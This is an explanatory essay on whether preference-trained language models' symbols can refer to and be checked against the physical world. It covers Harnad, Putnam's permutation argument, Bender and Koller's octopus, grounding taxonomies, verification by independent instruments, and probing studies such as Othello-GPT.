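# The symbol grounding problem for learned AI systems: can preference-trained models be checked against physical reality?

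## What is the symbol grounding problem, and what would count as solving it?

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the symbols inside a machine can be about things in the world without depending on human interpreters for their meaning. The word "dog" in a printed dictionary is about dogs because readers know what dogs are. A computer that stores and rearranges the same letters seems to be in the same position. Solving the problem means explaining what more the computer would need for its own states to be about dogs, whether or not anyone is reading them.

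The symbol grounding problem grew out of an older style of artificial intelligence, which tried to build thinking from symbols and rules. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) recounts one of the most influential formulations of that programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave in 1976. They held that one explains intelligent activity by describing structures of symbols and the processes that operate on them. Such a description does not include what the symbols stand for.

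### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates the problem with a dictionary. Suppose you have to learn Chinese as a second language and your only source is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings, never to what any of them means. Harnad thought this difficult but not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something close to it, using their first language and their experience of the things people write about. In his second version, you have to learn Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary. He thought this impossible, and closer to the situation of a machine that has only symbols.

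In John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese takes the place of a computer, following English rules for matching Chinese characters by shape. The person's answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that running a program can make a system appear to understand when it does not. If so, good answers alone do not settle whether the symbols mean anything to the system producing them.

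Defenders of the symbolic approach, including Jerry Fodor, replied that symbols get their meaning once the system has the right sort of connection to the world. Harnad agreed that connection matters but objected that "the right sort" leaves nearly all of the problem unexplained. If every entry in the dictionary already had its proper link to the world, hardly anyone would need the definitions. A camera gives the system an image, but the system must still pick out which part of the image is the horse.

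Harnad's solution builds symbols up from a machine's sensory contact with objects, and he proposed two tests of whether an interpretation of the symbols holds. The formal test requires the system to meet the full definition of a symbol system, in which explicit rules combine arbitrary tokens by their shape alone and the whole can be systematically interpreted. The behavioural test requires the system to discriminate, identify and describe all the objects and states of affairs that its symbols refer to. Harnad held that if a system passes both, its own abilities fix what its symbols mean, though this would still not guarantee subjective meaning. The behavioural test is a high bar, but it tests a general ability, so a system that passes can still be wrong in a particular case, just as a person who passes it for water and temperature can misjudge how hot a bath is.

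### From symbols to vectors

A language model is a neural network, and Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems. Their patterns of connection cannot be broken down and recombined under formal rules, as sentences can. His own proposed solution used neural networks to learn which features of a sensory image go with which name. So it is not obvious that his problem applies to language models.

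Software cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms these vectors by arithmetic it has learned. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

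Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of recorded text. After each prediction, a procedure checks which token actually came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable in that context. Words that appear in similar contexts come to have vectors that are close together.

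A pretrained network can continue a text in any of the ways its sources might have, which is not very useful to someone who wants an answer. In preference training, the next stage, human or AI raters compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. The raters see only text unless they are given more. Developers then adjust the network to produce more outputs like the preferred ones, either directly from the comparisons or through a reward model, a second network trained on the comparisons to score outputs. The aims usually include helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy.

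In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière restated Harnad's question for systems of this kind. The network manipulates vectors solely by their numerical values, so they ask how those vectors can refer to real entities and properties, and not merely relate to other vectors, without help from an outside interpreter. Harnad's tokens were arbitrary, so any squiggle could have stood for "dog". The statistics of human usage determine a vector's position, and philosophers disagree about how much this structure helps. But the circularity seems to remain, since numbers lead to other numbers just as dictionary definitions lead to other definitions.

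The same paper explains why nobody raises this problem about photocopiers. A copied letter has a human author who meant something by it. A language model mostly produces sentences that no particular person wrote, so their meaning can't be traced to an author.

### The water in the tank

Suppose that the operator of a heating plant asks a language model about a storage tank, and the model produces the sentence "the water in the tank is at 80 °C". There are three things to ask about it:

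- Is the statement about that water?
- Is it true?
- If it were wrong, could the error be caught and corrected?

People who ask whether a model is "grounded" may be asking about aboutness, truth or correction. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, separates some of the layers involved. The model outputs a string of characters, which becomes a claim only under an interpretation. The claim is then true or false because of how the world is. Aboutness concerns the step from string to claim, and truth the step from claim to world. Correction also requires a way for information about the state of the world to reach whoever or whatever is making the claim.

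A model's internal state can be about something and still be wrong about it. Even if the state concerns the temperature of this tank, on whichever theory of meaning turns out to be right, the water may be at 62 °C when the model's output gives a different temperature. A statement can only be a mistake about the tank if it is about the tank, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the possibility of error as part of what it is to represent anything. Showing that a model's states have content would therefore show that the model can be wrong, but not how often it is right.

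A statement can be true even when nothing would have exposed it had it been false. Suppose the water in the tank is at 80 °C, and a model with no link to the tank says so because manuals and old forum posts tend to give that figure for tanks like this one. If the heater had failed overnight, the model would have produced the same sentence, and nobody relying on it would have noticed the error. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a similar example, the sentence "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated laboratory assay can produce that sentence, with logs and standards that would expose an error. A text-only system can produce it too, because numbers like that are typical of the genre. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the assay gives an error a good chance of being detected.

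A false statement can also be correctable. Suppose a worn sensor in a tank gives the model a reading of 80 °C when the water is at 74 °C, and the model reports 80 °C. A second thermometer gives a different reading, an alarm sounds, and a technician replaces the sensor. The statement was false for a few minutes, but the means of correcting it were working throughout. Reynolds uses the term "corrective control" for cases where live and sufficiently independent routes can detect and repair a fresh error. He attributes this control to an "arrangement", which is the model together with the sensors, records, tools and reviewers used for a given task. The same model could therefore have corrective control over tank temperatures in one plant and none in the plant next door, and examining the model alone would not show which plant had it.

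Correcting a model may not require its internal states to be about anything. When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument on a philosophy blog in 2026, a commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière had already said that their claim concerns content and implies nothing about understanding. But people can check a thermometer by interpreting the reading themselves and comparing it with the water being measured. They can check a model's sentences in the same way, even if Stegemann is right and the model's vectors mean nothing to it.

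### Five things called "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as the name "Paris" connects to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding is a link between a word or concept and the system's own sensory and motor states, as between "football" and the movements of kicking.
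- Relational grounding links words to other words, as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by what they say.
- Epistemic grounding links words to a store of recorded information, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding explains aboutness, meaning how a representation comes to be about something. The other four kinds only connect one representation to another, though this may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in the inferences they license. They think language models can have referential grounding, partly because preference training selects internal states that help produce accurate answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding explains aboutness but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

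The four relations that they set aside matter much more for truth and correction. Epistemic grounding is the obvious case. If the plant keeps a log of the tank's temperature and the model retrieves the latest entry, its statement is far more likely to be true, and if the log updates every minute, a change in the water will soon change the answer. A sensor connected to the model could do the same job, provided that it works. Communicative grounding matters when the site has two tanks and the operator means the other one. Relational grounding can expose an absurdity, such as liquid water at 180 °C in an open tank, because it conflicts with what is written about boiling. It can't help determine whether the water is at 80 °C or 62 °C, since both are ordinary temperatures for hot water.

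Records can serve as a standard only for what they contain. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* counts an answer as sound when every claim in it is among those a person could draw from human-written sources, though it grants that the sources may contain untruths. This standard is sensible for the paper's own example, the inputs to photosynthesis, but written sources don't contain this afternoon's temperature in a particular tank. A model that declines to answer is always sound under this definition because it claims nothing, and declining would be the right response for a model with no link to the tank.

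### What "verified" can mean

A claim about the physical world is verified, in the useful sense, when someone has tested it, or the process that produces such claims, over a stated range and found errors no larger than a stated size. Requiring proof would rule out every such claim, whether a model or an engineer made it, because a statement about a tank of water, for example, cannot be proved the way a theorem can.

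Suppose the tank now has a sensor that supplies readings to the model. An engineer puts a reference thermometer next to the sensor, heats the water in steps from 40 °C to 90 °C, and compares the model's statement with the reference at each step. If the two never differ by more than 1 °C, the engineer can conclude that the model's statements about this tank's temperature are accurate to within about a degree between 40 °C and 90 °C, at that depth, with that sensor, at the time of the test. The test does not show whether they are accurate for steam at 130 °C. The result may not hold at the bottom of the tank, where the water is often cooler, or next year, when the sensor may have drifted.

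It matters that the engineer changed the temperature, because a model that always outputs "80" would pass any number of tests on water at 80 °C. We need to see the output change with the temperature before we have reason to think that one depends on the other.

The comparison must also use a source independent of the model and its sensor. Asking the model whether it is sure adds no information about the water, and a second display wired to the same sensor repeats any fault in that sensor. A *verified connection* is therefore a link between a model's claims and physical conditions that someone has tested, within a stated range, using a check that does not rely on the model's own output as evidence.

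The number of comparisons needed depends on the acceptable error rate. If an engineer checks 100 statements drawn at random from normal operation and finds no error larger than the stated size, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3 per cent. Establishing a rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 checks with no such error. No finite number of checks can establish a rate of zero, and these figures apply only while operation stays as it was when the engineer drew the sample.

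The reference thermometer can be wrong as well. Someone compared it with a better instrument, and someone else compared that one with a standard, but these comparisons weren't proofs either. In Reynolds's account of fever, the feeling of heat, thermometer readings, calibration standards, records and estimates of normal body temperature have each led people to adjust the others over time. A reading of 39 °C is trustworthy because people have checked such readings against several partly independent methods that could have given conflicting results, and found out why when the results did conflict.

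## Can the structure of symbols alone fix what they refer to?

A dictionary's definitions connect "boiler" to "water" and "heat" but not to "parliament", and a language model's vectors record such connections in far more detail. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such connections, however many there are, can't narrow the possible assignments of words to things down to one.

### Shuffling the referents

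Take a heating plant with three objects: a boiler, a tank and a radiator. There is one property, being hot, and one relation, feeding, which holds when water flows from one object to another. The boiler and the tank are hot and the radiator is cold. The boiler feeds the tank, which feeds the radiator.

If we shuffled the names so that "boiler" referred to the tank, "tank" to the radiator and "radiator" to the boiler, and changed nothing else, some true sentences would become false. "The tank is hot" would be about the radiator, which is cold. But Putnam also reinterprets "hot" and "feeds" to match. If "hot" used to apply to an object, it now applies to whatever the shuffle puts in that object's place. "Feeds" changes in the same way, pair by pair.

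| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "boiler" | the boiler | the tank |
| "tank" | the tank | the radiator |
| "radiator" | the radiator | the boiler |
| "hot" applies to | boiler, tank | tank, radiator |
| "feeds" holds from | boiler to tank, tank to radiator | tank to radiator, radiator to boiler |

"The tank is hot" is still true, because it is now about the radiator, which is on the new list for "hot". "The radiator is hot" is still false, because it is now about the boiler, which is not on that list. "The boiler feeds the tank" is still true, because it now pairs the tank with the radiator, and that pair is on the new list for "feeds". General statements such as "everything hot feeds something" also keep their truth values, because the shuffle doesn't add or remove any objects.

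The same method works for any number of objects. Let I(n) be the object that a name n refers to, and let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to an object so that every object is reached exactly once. On the new reading, n refers to π(I(n)), and "feeds" applies to π(x) and π(y) exactly when it applied to x and y on the old reading. So "n feeds m" is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. Sentences built from these with "not", "and", "every" and "some" also keep their truth values.

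The new meaning of "hot" looks like a list that happens to work today and might fail once the radiator warms up. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam addressed this problem by letting the reinterpretation vary with circumstances. In his reading of "a cat is on a mat", "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as under the usual reading.

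This matters for language models because a body of text, however large, is a collection of sentences. If two readings agree on whether each sentence is true in every possible situation, neither the sentences nor statistics about which ones people tend to write can be evidence for one reading over the other.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a related difficulty for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern in which its parts are related but not what the parts or the relations are. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Given a spoon, a coin and a key, the pairs spoon–coin and coin–key form a relation with the same pattern as "feeds". Someone who knew only that some relation with this pattern held among the things in the plant would therefore know hardly anything about the plant, except that it contained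 enough things. Newman concluded that purely structural knowledge amounts to little more than a count of objects.

His point applies whenever researchers report that a model's vectors share their structure with something in the world, as they have for colours and places. Such a result means little unless the researchers name the two relations in advance, for example distance between vectors and distance in kilometres.

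### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against learning meaning from text in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined an expression's meaning as its relation to communicative intents, the things a speaker uses it to convey, which concern something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form, such as strings of characters, has no way to learn that relation.

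In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict the second speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts replying in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the first speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which the second speaker often said. But when a bear chases her and she asks what weapon she could make from a couple of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

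Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to expose it eventually. In 2019 they typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, an early language model, which returned "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction has held up poorly with newer models, from which Anders Søgaard, who works on both philosophy and language technology, later got decent advice about bears and catapults. He also noted that many fluent English speakers could not help with a catapult, so the question tests experience as much as language.

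Their claim about reference does not depend on how good the octopus's replies are, because even good advice consists only of more strings. If someone put a coconut, a rope and a nail in front of the octopus, it would not know which one was the coconut.

In a second thought experiment, developers train a model on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They then show it a picture and ask how many dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller called this test ridiculous to make the point that the training data lack the information needed to answer, and that more data of the same kind would lack it too. They accepted that text sometimes comes with extra information, such as the unit tests in collections of computer code, which are short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input. A learner equipped to recognise these checks might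 work out what the code does, but Bender and Koller counted this as partial grounding, not as learning from form.

### How much can a learner get from true statements?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a learner could learn from such checks. In their setup, the learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source that always answers correctly, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, for instance whether "2+2" equals "4". The learner's computing time is unlimited, but it must stop after a finite number of questions. It must then store a representation of each expression. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must determine from two stored representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

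If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can always succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, checking whether each one equals the target expression, and storing the position of the first that does. Expressions with the same value then get the same position.

The learner's task can become impossible when the values of expressions depend on context. The proof uses a family of tiny programs, each with a visible number n, a hidden number M that may be infinite, and a function that returns "True" if n is less than M. The learner has to represent this function so that the second program can determine, for every n, whether it equals "True". Suppose the learner tries values of n up to 1,000, gets "yes" each time, and stops. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner has stored the same representation in both cases, so it will be wrong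 in one of them. Asking more questions only raises the finite value of M that the learner can't distinguish from infinity.

Some of the assumptions behind this result make the learner's task easier, and others make it harder. An oracle that is always right is far more helpful than real text. But the learner must not make a single error in any context, and the hidden number has no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a maximum of one million. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the text around it, so the model doesn't cover a sentence about the current temperature of a tank. They prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder still.

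The positive result is more relevant to reference than the negative one. A learner that succeeds will store the same number for "2+6" and "8", so it can tell that they are equal. But nothing it has stored makes their shared value eight rather than, say, the city of Paris. Putnam's shuffle would leave all the oracle's answers unchanged. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system with only text does not have meaning if meaning consists in picking out things in the world.

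### Two replies

Researchers disagree on these questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, roughly half the respondents thought training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

One reply is that meaning doesn't need reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning lies mostly in its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to others in a person's thinking. For example, we can imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house, or exist only online. Nobody considered all these cases when learning the word, so knowing it can't be a matter of having a list of the things it refers to. What people know is roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that the letter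 gets delivered. Terms can also be meaningful when there is no object to point at, as with "justice", or when there could not be one, as with "perpetual motion machine".

On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter" and "payment" are related already has an important part of their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think text contains enough clues for this because human thought produced it. Similarly, one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite a 1980 physics result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single quantity measured over time.

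Piantadosi and Hill's argument is a good answer to the claim that text-trained models have no meaning at all, but it is a weaker account of reference. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they also say that the right relations between concepts let you determine the referent. However, Putnam's shuffle changes the referents while keeping all the relations between words. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. Such a gap may not matter for "justice", but it matters for "the water in the tank" because the operator is asking about one particular body of water.

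Søgaard agrees that reference matters but thinks structure can supply it. His argument starts from machine translation, where researchers can align the word vectors of two languages and translate between them without any matched word pairs to start from, because the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape. Bender and Koller had written that if such translation became accurate enough, it might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Søgaard instead concludes that the vectors share a shape because people use all languages to talk about the same world.

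He imagines a radio, tuned to a talk channel, that has a language model and a one-pixel camera. From the talk it learns that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts and that "yellow" and "turquoise" do not. Over the years its arrangement of colour words comes to match how people perceive colours. The camera's colour values have their own arrangement. Unless the colours are evenly spaced on a sphere, the two arrangements fit together in only one way. The radio could then match each word to its colour without anyone naming a colour for it.

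Søgaard also tried a version of this with real models, fitting word vectors to the vectors of an image classifier. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the correct word was among the nearest 100 out of 79,059 candidates, where chance would give about one case in 800. But he used a few correctly paired images and words to fit the map, so the experiment shows that the two arrangements are similar but doesn't show that they can be matched without any pairs.

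### Where the two sides part

The heating plant illustrates the disagreement between Putnam and Søgaard. Suppose "feeds" must mean that water flows from one object to another. There are six ways to assign three names to three objects, but only one makes both "the boiler feeds the tank" and "the tank feeds the radiator" true, because the chain has a distinct first, middle and last member. If the plant were a ring in which each object fed the next, three of the six assignments would work. So Søgaard is right that an asymmetric structure can be matched in only one way if the relations are fixed in advance. But Putnam does not fix them, and once "feeds" can stand for any set of pairs of objects, all six assignments work for the chain as well.

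Søgaard's radio depends on the same condition. The match works only under the requirement that closeness between word vectors correspond to closeness between colours as the camera registers them. The radio also has more than text, because the camera responds to light.

In 1984 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a reason why "feeds" can't stand for just any set of pairs. He thought some properties and relations are more natural than others. Hot things are alike in some respect, whereas "being the tank or the radiator" is only a list. On his account, natural properties are more eligible as referents, and the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making the sentences true with giving the words eligible referents. The shuffled reading is then incorrect because it makes "hot" refer to something that is only a list.

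Putnam replied that proposals of this kind only add more theory. "Words refer to eligible properties" is another sentence, and "refer" and "eligible" can be reinterpreted along with every other word. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to be eligible, whether or not anyone says that it is.

Lewis seems right about that. But the naturalness of heat is a fact about the world, not about symbols, so even on his view structure alone does not fix reference. The world must also make some readings better than others. A text-trained system would benefit from this even if it sensed nothing and was connected to nothing, because heat would still be natural.

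Eligibility doesn't settle which particular thing a word refers to, though. Suppose a company builds two identical plants, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. A description of the layout fits both, and "feeds" stands for the same natural relation in both. Nothing in the description makes "the tank" refer to the tank in Leeds rather than the one in Lyon. Adding an address would, but only if the words in the address already refer to places.

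### How small an anchor would be enough?

If symbols need something outside their own structure to fix what they refer to, a small amount may be enough. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. It is useless to a modern reader until somebody finds a short text in both Linear A and English. The reader can then translate the encyclopaedia, even though the short text contains only a tiny part of the information.

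The key can be short because the people who wrote the encyclopaedia were describing a world the reader also lives in. If a random process had produced a book with the same amount of information in the statistical sense, any key that turned it into truths about the world would have to be huge, because the key itself would have to contain those truths.

Patterns within a text can reduce the outside information needed to fix what its words refer to. For example, "gavagai" might mean either rabbit or cooked meal, and "snark" might mean fur. If "snark" nearly always appears alongside "gavagai", then "gavagai" probably means rabbit. But this pattern is evidence only because the reader has already narrowed the possible meanings to a short list of sensible ones, which Putnam's argument does not allow.

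In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) measured how many words of a single language a reader must already know to learn the rest from a dictionary. They treated the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. Someone who knows what horses and stripes are can learn "zebra" from a definition. But if a dictionary defines "hot" in terms of "heat" and "heat" in terms of "hot", the reader has to know one of them already. The starting set must therefore include at least one word from every such circle, and the smallest set that does so was about 1 per cent of the dictionary.

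*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) notes that finding this set is NP-complete for networks in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large network.

One per cent is probably too low for a machine. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues say only that such a set is enough in principle, not necessarily in practice. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad explains that the count leaves out function words, such as "the" and "not", because he thinks they need no grounding. He also points out that lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, who already know how definitions work and can follow the grammar.

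The number of names an anchor settles also depends on whether it fixes an object or a relation. Suppose we are free to reinterpret "feeds", and we tie the name "boiler" to the boiler. The other two names can still be assigned in two ways, so we need a second tie. In a plant with a thousand objects, we would need 999. If we instead tie "feeds" to the flow of water, that single tie settles all three names in the chain, and it would also settle a chain of a thousand. A small anchor can therefore be enough if it fixes the relations. Armstrong's reader and the dictionary's reader both have such an anchor, because they already know a language and interpret its relations in the ordinary way.

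### Is borrowed grounding still grounding?

Language models train on text by people who already had such anchors. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue that this is how the models get around the symbol grounding problem. Their formal analysis compares two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults written sources and interprets them. On the machine route, the person writes a prompt for a trained model and interprets the string the model returns. They represent these steps as relations instead of functions, because one question can have several phrasings and one string several readings.

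Their diagram also has an arrow for experience that runs from people directly to the world, but the machine route has no such arrow. The model's only contact with Paris is through its human sources. By their account, a model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" learns that people say this, not that it is true. They make a similar objection to Piantadosi and Hill. A model's states may be related to one another as human concepts are, but human concepts also depend on sensing things and on giving and asking for reasons, which the model does not do. They accept that some internal states may track features of the world, but say that any resulting reference would be derivative because it would depend on human-grounded text.

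But derivative reference could still be reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* accepts that people can be connected to Paris by reading reliable documents. Similarly, a historian who writes about ancient Carthage has never experienced it, but her words still refer to it. So a lack of direct experience of a thing can't by itself rule out reference to it. Unlike a language model, the historian has experienced other things and has to answer to her colleagues. Those differences may matter, but the diagram can't show that they do. It records that the model has no experience, but the claim that reference requires experience needs a separate argument.

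The analysis is much stronger as an argument that models depend on human sources. A model with only text can check whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Berlin only against more text. If everyone who wrote about a storage tank made the same mistake about it, the model would have no way to find out. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé say that models add nothing to the grounding people have achieved and can only lose some of it, by producing claims that the human sources don't support.

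Floridi, Jia and Tohmé extend this argument to images, tools and sensors, which they count as further content for the model to process. The argument is less convincing for sensors. People chose the Celsius scale and built the thermometer in the tank, but the water's temperature determines the reading. A model that receives the reading still depends on people for the meaning of "°C", but not for a description of the water in the tank. They would reply that processing a reading is not the same as experiencing warmth, and they may be right. Either way, an engineer with a reference thermometer can check whether the model's statements track the water's temperature.

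## What do text-trained models represent about the physical world?

Besides checking a language model's statements with instruments such as thermometers, some researchers look inside the model. As it processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers have searched these for representations of colours, places, dates and the positions of pieces on a board.

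### Reading a variable and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about where cities are. She gives the model many city names and records the activations each one produces. She then fits a probe on some of the cities. A probe is a small classifier or regression, and this one predicts latitude and longitude from the activations. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the probe accurately places the cities it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain information about location.

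A probe's success at predicting location doesn't yet show that the network represents location, because the probe may be computing it. For example, if the activations only stored the list of moves in a board game, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board position itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and, for comparison, fitting the same probe to an untrained network with random weights.

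The network may also contain the information without using it. An accountant could estimate last winter's temperatures from a heating plant's fuel bills, because cold weather raises fuel use, but the billing software doesn't use temperature.

An intervention tests whether the network uses a variable that a probe can decode from its activations. The researcher keeps the input fixed, changes the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, and lets the network finish its computation. If the network uses the variable, its output should change to match the new value. The researcher also makes random changes of the same size for comparison, since any large disturbance might alter the output.

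### A board that the network never saw

The best-known study of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square and must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of their own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change several squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, but nothing in the data indicated that the tokens stood for squares or that some squares were neighbours. They trained one version on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training, compared with 5 per cent after training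 on championship games and 0.01 per cent after training on random games.

Memorised games can't explain this result. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any of the games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A two-layer probe got 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that a two-layer probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network, so the evidence that the network represents the board depends heavily on the intervention.

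Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, against 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The average was 0.06 mistakes in another 1,000 cases where the altered board could not arise in any legal game, and so could not have appeared in training.

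Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of the remaining doubt about the probe. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent using colours. They could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer, after which the model made an average of 0.10 mistakes.

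Nanda and colleagues found that the network's representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network probably uses the representation alongside simpler rules.

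Later studies have repeated the main result. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes work that found a linear representation of the board even in a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. After training on all the random games, the models made illegal next moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. For models trained from scratch on championship games, it rose from about 5 per cent for one move to between 22 and 28 per cent for two.

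Yuan and Søgaard also found that the vectors of different models could be closely aligned, and they offer this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn meaning from form. But the models were trained on the same games, so the alignment doesn't show that any of them is connected to an actual board.

Othello-GPT is good evidence that predicting the next token can lead a network to build and use an internal model of what produced the data. But Othello is a very favourable case because the list of moves determines the whole board, whereas text about a heating plant leaves out nearly everything that happens there.

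### Colours, places and dates

Similar studies of ordinary language began with colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) used 330 colour chips that English speakers had named. It placed the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people, and compared these distances with those between language models' vectors for the colour terms. The two arrangements were significantly similar, more so for warm colours than for cool ones.

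Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether locations and dates could be predicted from the activations of Llama 2 models. They fitted linear probes to the activations for tens of thousands of names and measured R², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe accounts for. In the largest model, R² was about 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world and about 0.84 for the dates of historical figures. It was only about 0.36 for places within New York City, perhaps because people seldom write down where places in a city are relative to one another.

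These results are strong evidence that text carries some information about the physical world. But most of them come from reading variables out of models, so they are weaker evidence that the models use those variables than the Othello interventions are. The probes also recovered lasting facts that many people have recorded, such as the location of Lyon, rather than temporary ones, such as the temperature of a particular tank.

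Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared human and model ratings of 4,442 words. The models matched people best on ratings that had little to do with the senses or the body, such as how pleasant a thing is. They did less well on sensory ratings, such as how much people experience a thing through smell, and worst on motor ratings, such as how much people act on it with the foot. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on visual features.

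Xu and colleagues asked the models for numbers and did not probe their activations, so their result does not contradict the colour study. The pattern is what we would expect if people write a lot about whether flowers are pleasant and little about which muscles they use to pick one. The improvement from images also suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the training data.

### Do different networks arrive at the same picture?

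If text, images and actions all reflect the same world, networks trained on them separately might arrive at similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that representations are converging in this way as models improve. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then measured how often the captions that a language model represented as most similar belonged to the pictures that a vision model represented as most similar. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models. But the best score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

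They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026) set out and criticise in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. The argument assumes that the world is a series of events and that each kind of observation, such as pixels or words, gives every event a distinct label. The quantity log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] compares how often two events a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. Changing the labels doesn't change these probabilities, so with unlimited data, networks that learn these values from pictures and from words would end up with the same arrangement of vectors, apart from a rotation.

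Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing does not record observations. Even when it does, it rarely gives different physical states distinct labels. For example, "the water in the tank is hot" fits water at 62 °C and at 80 °C, which a thermometer would tell apart.

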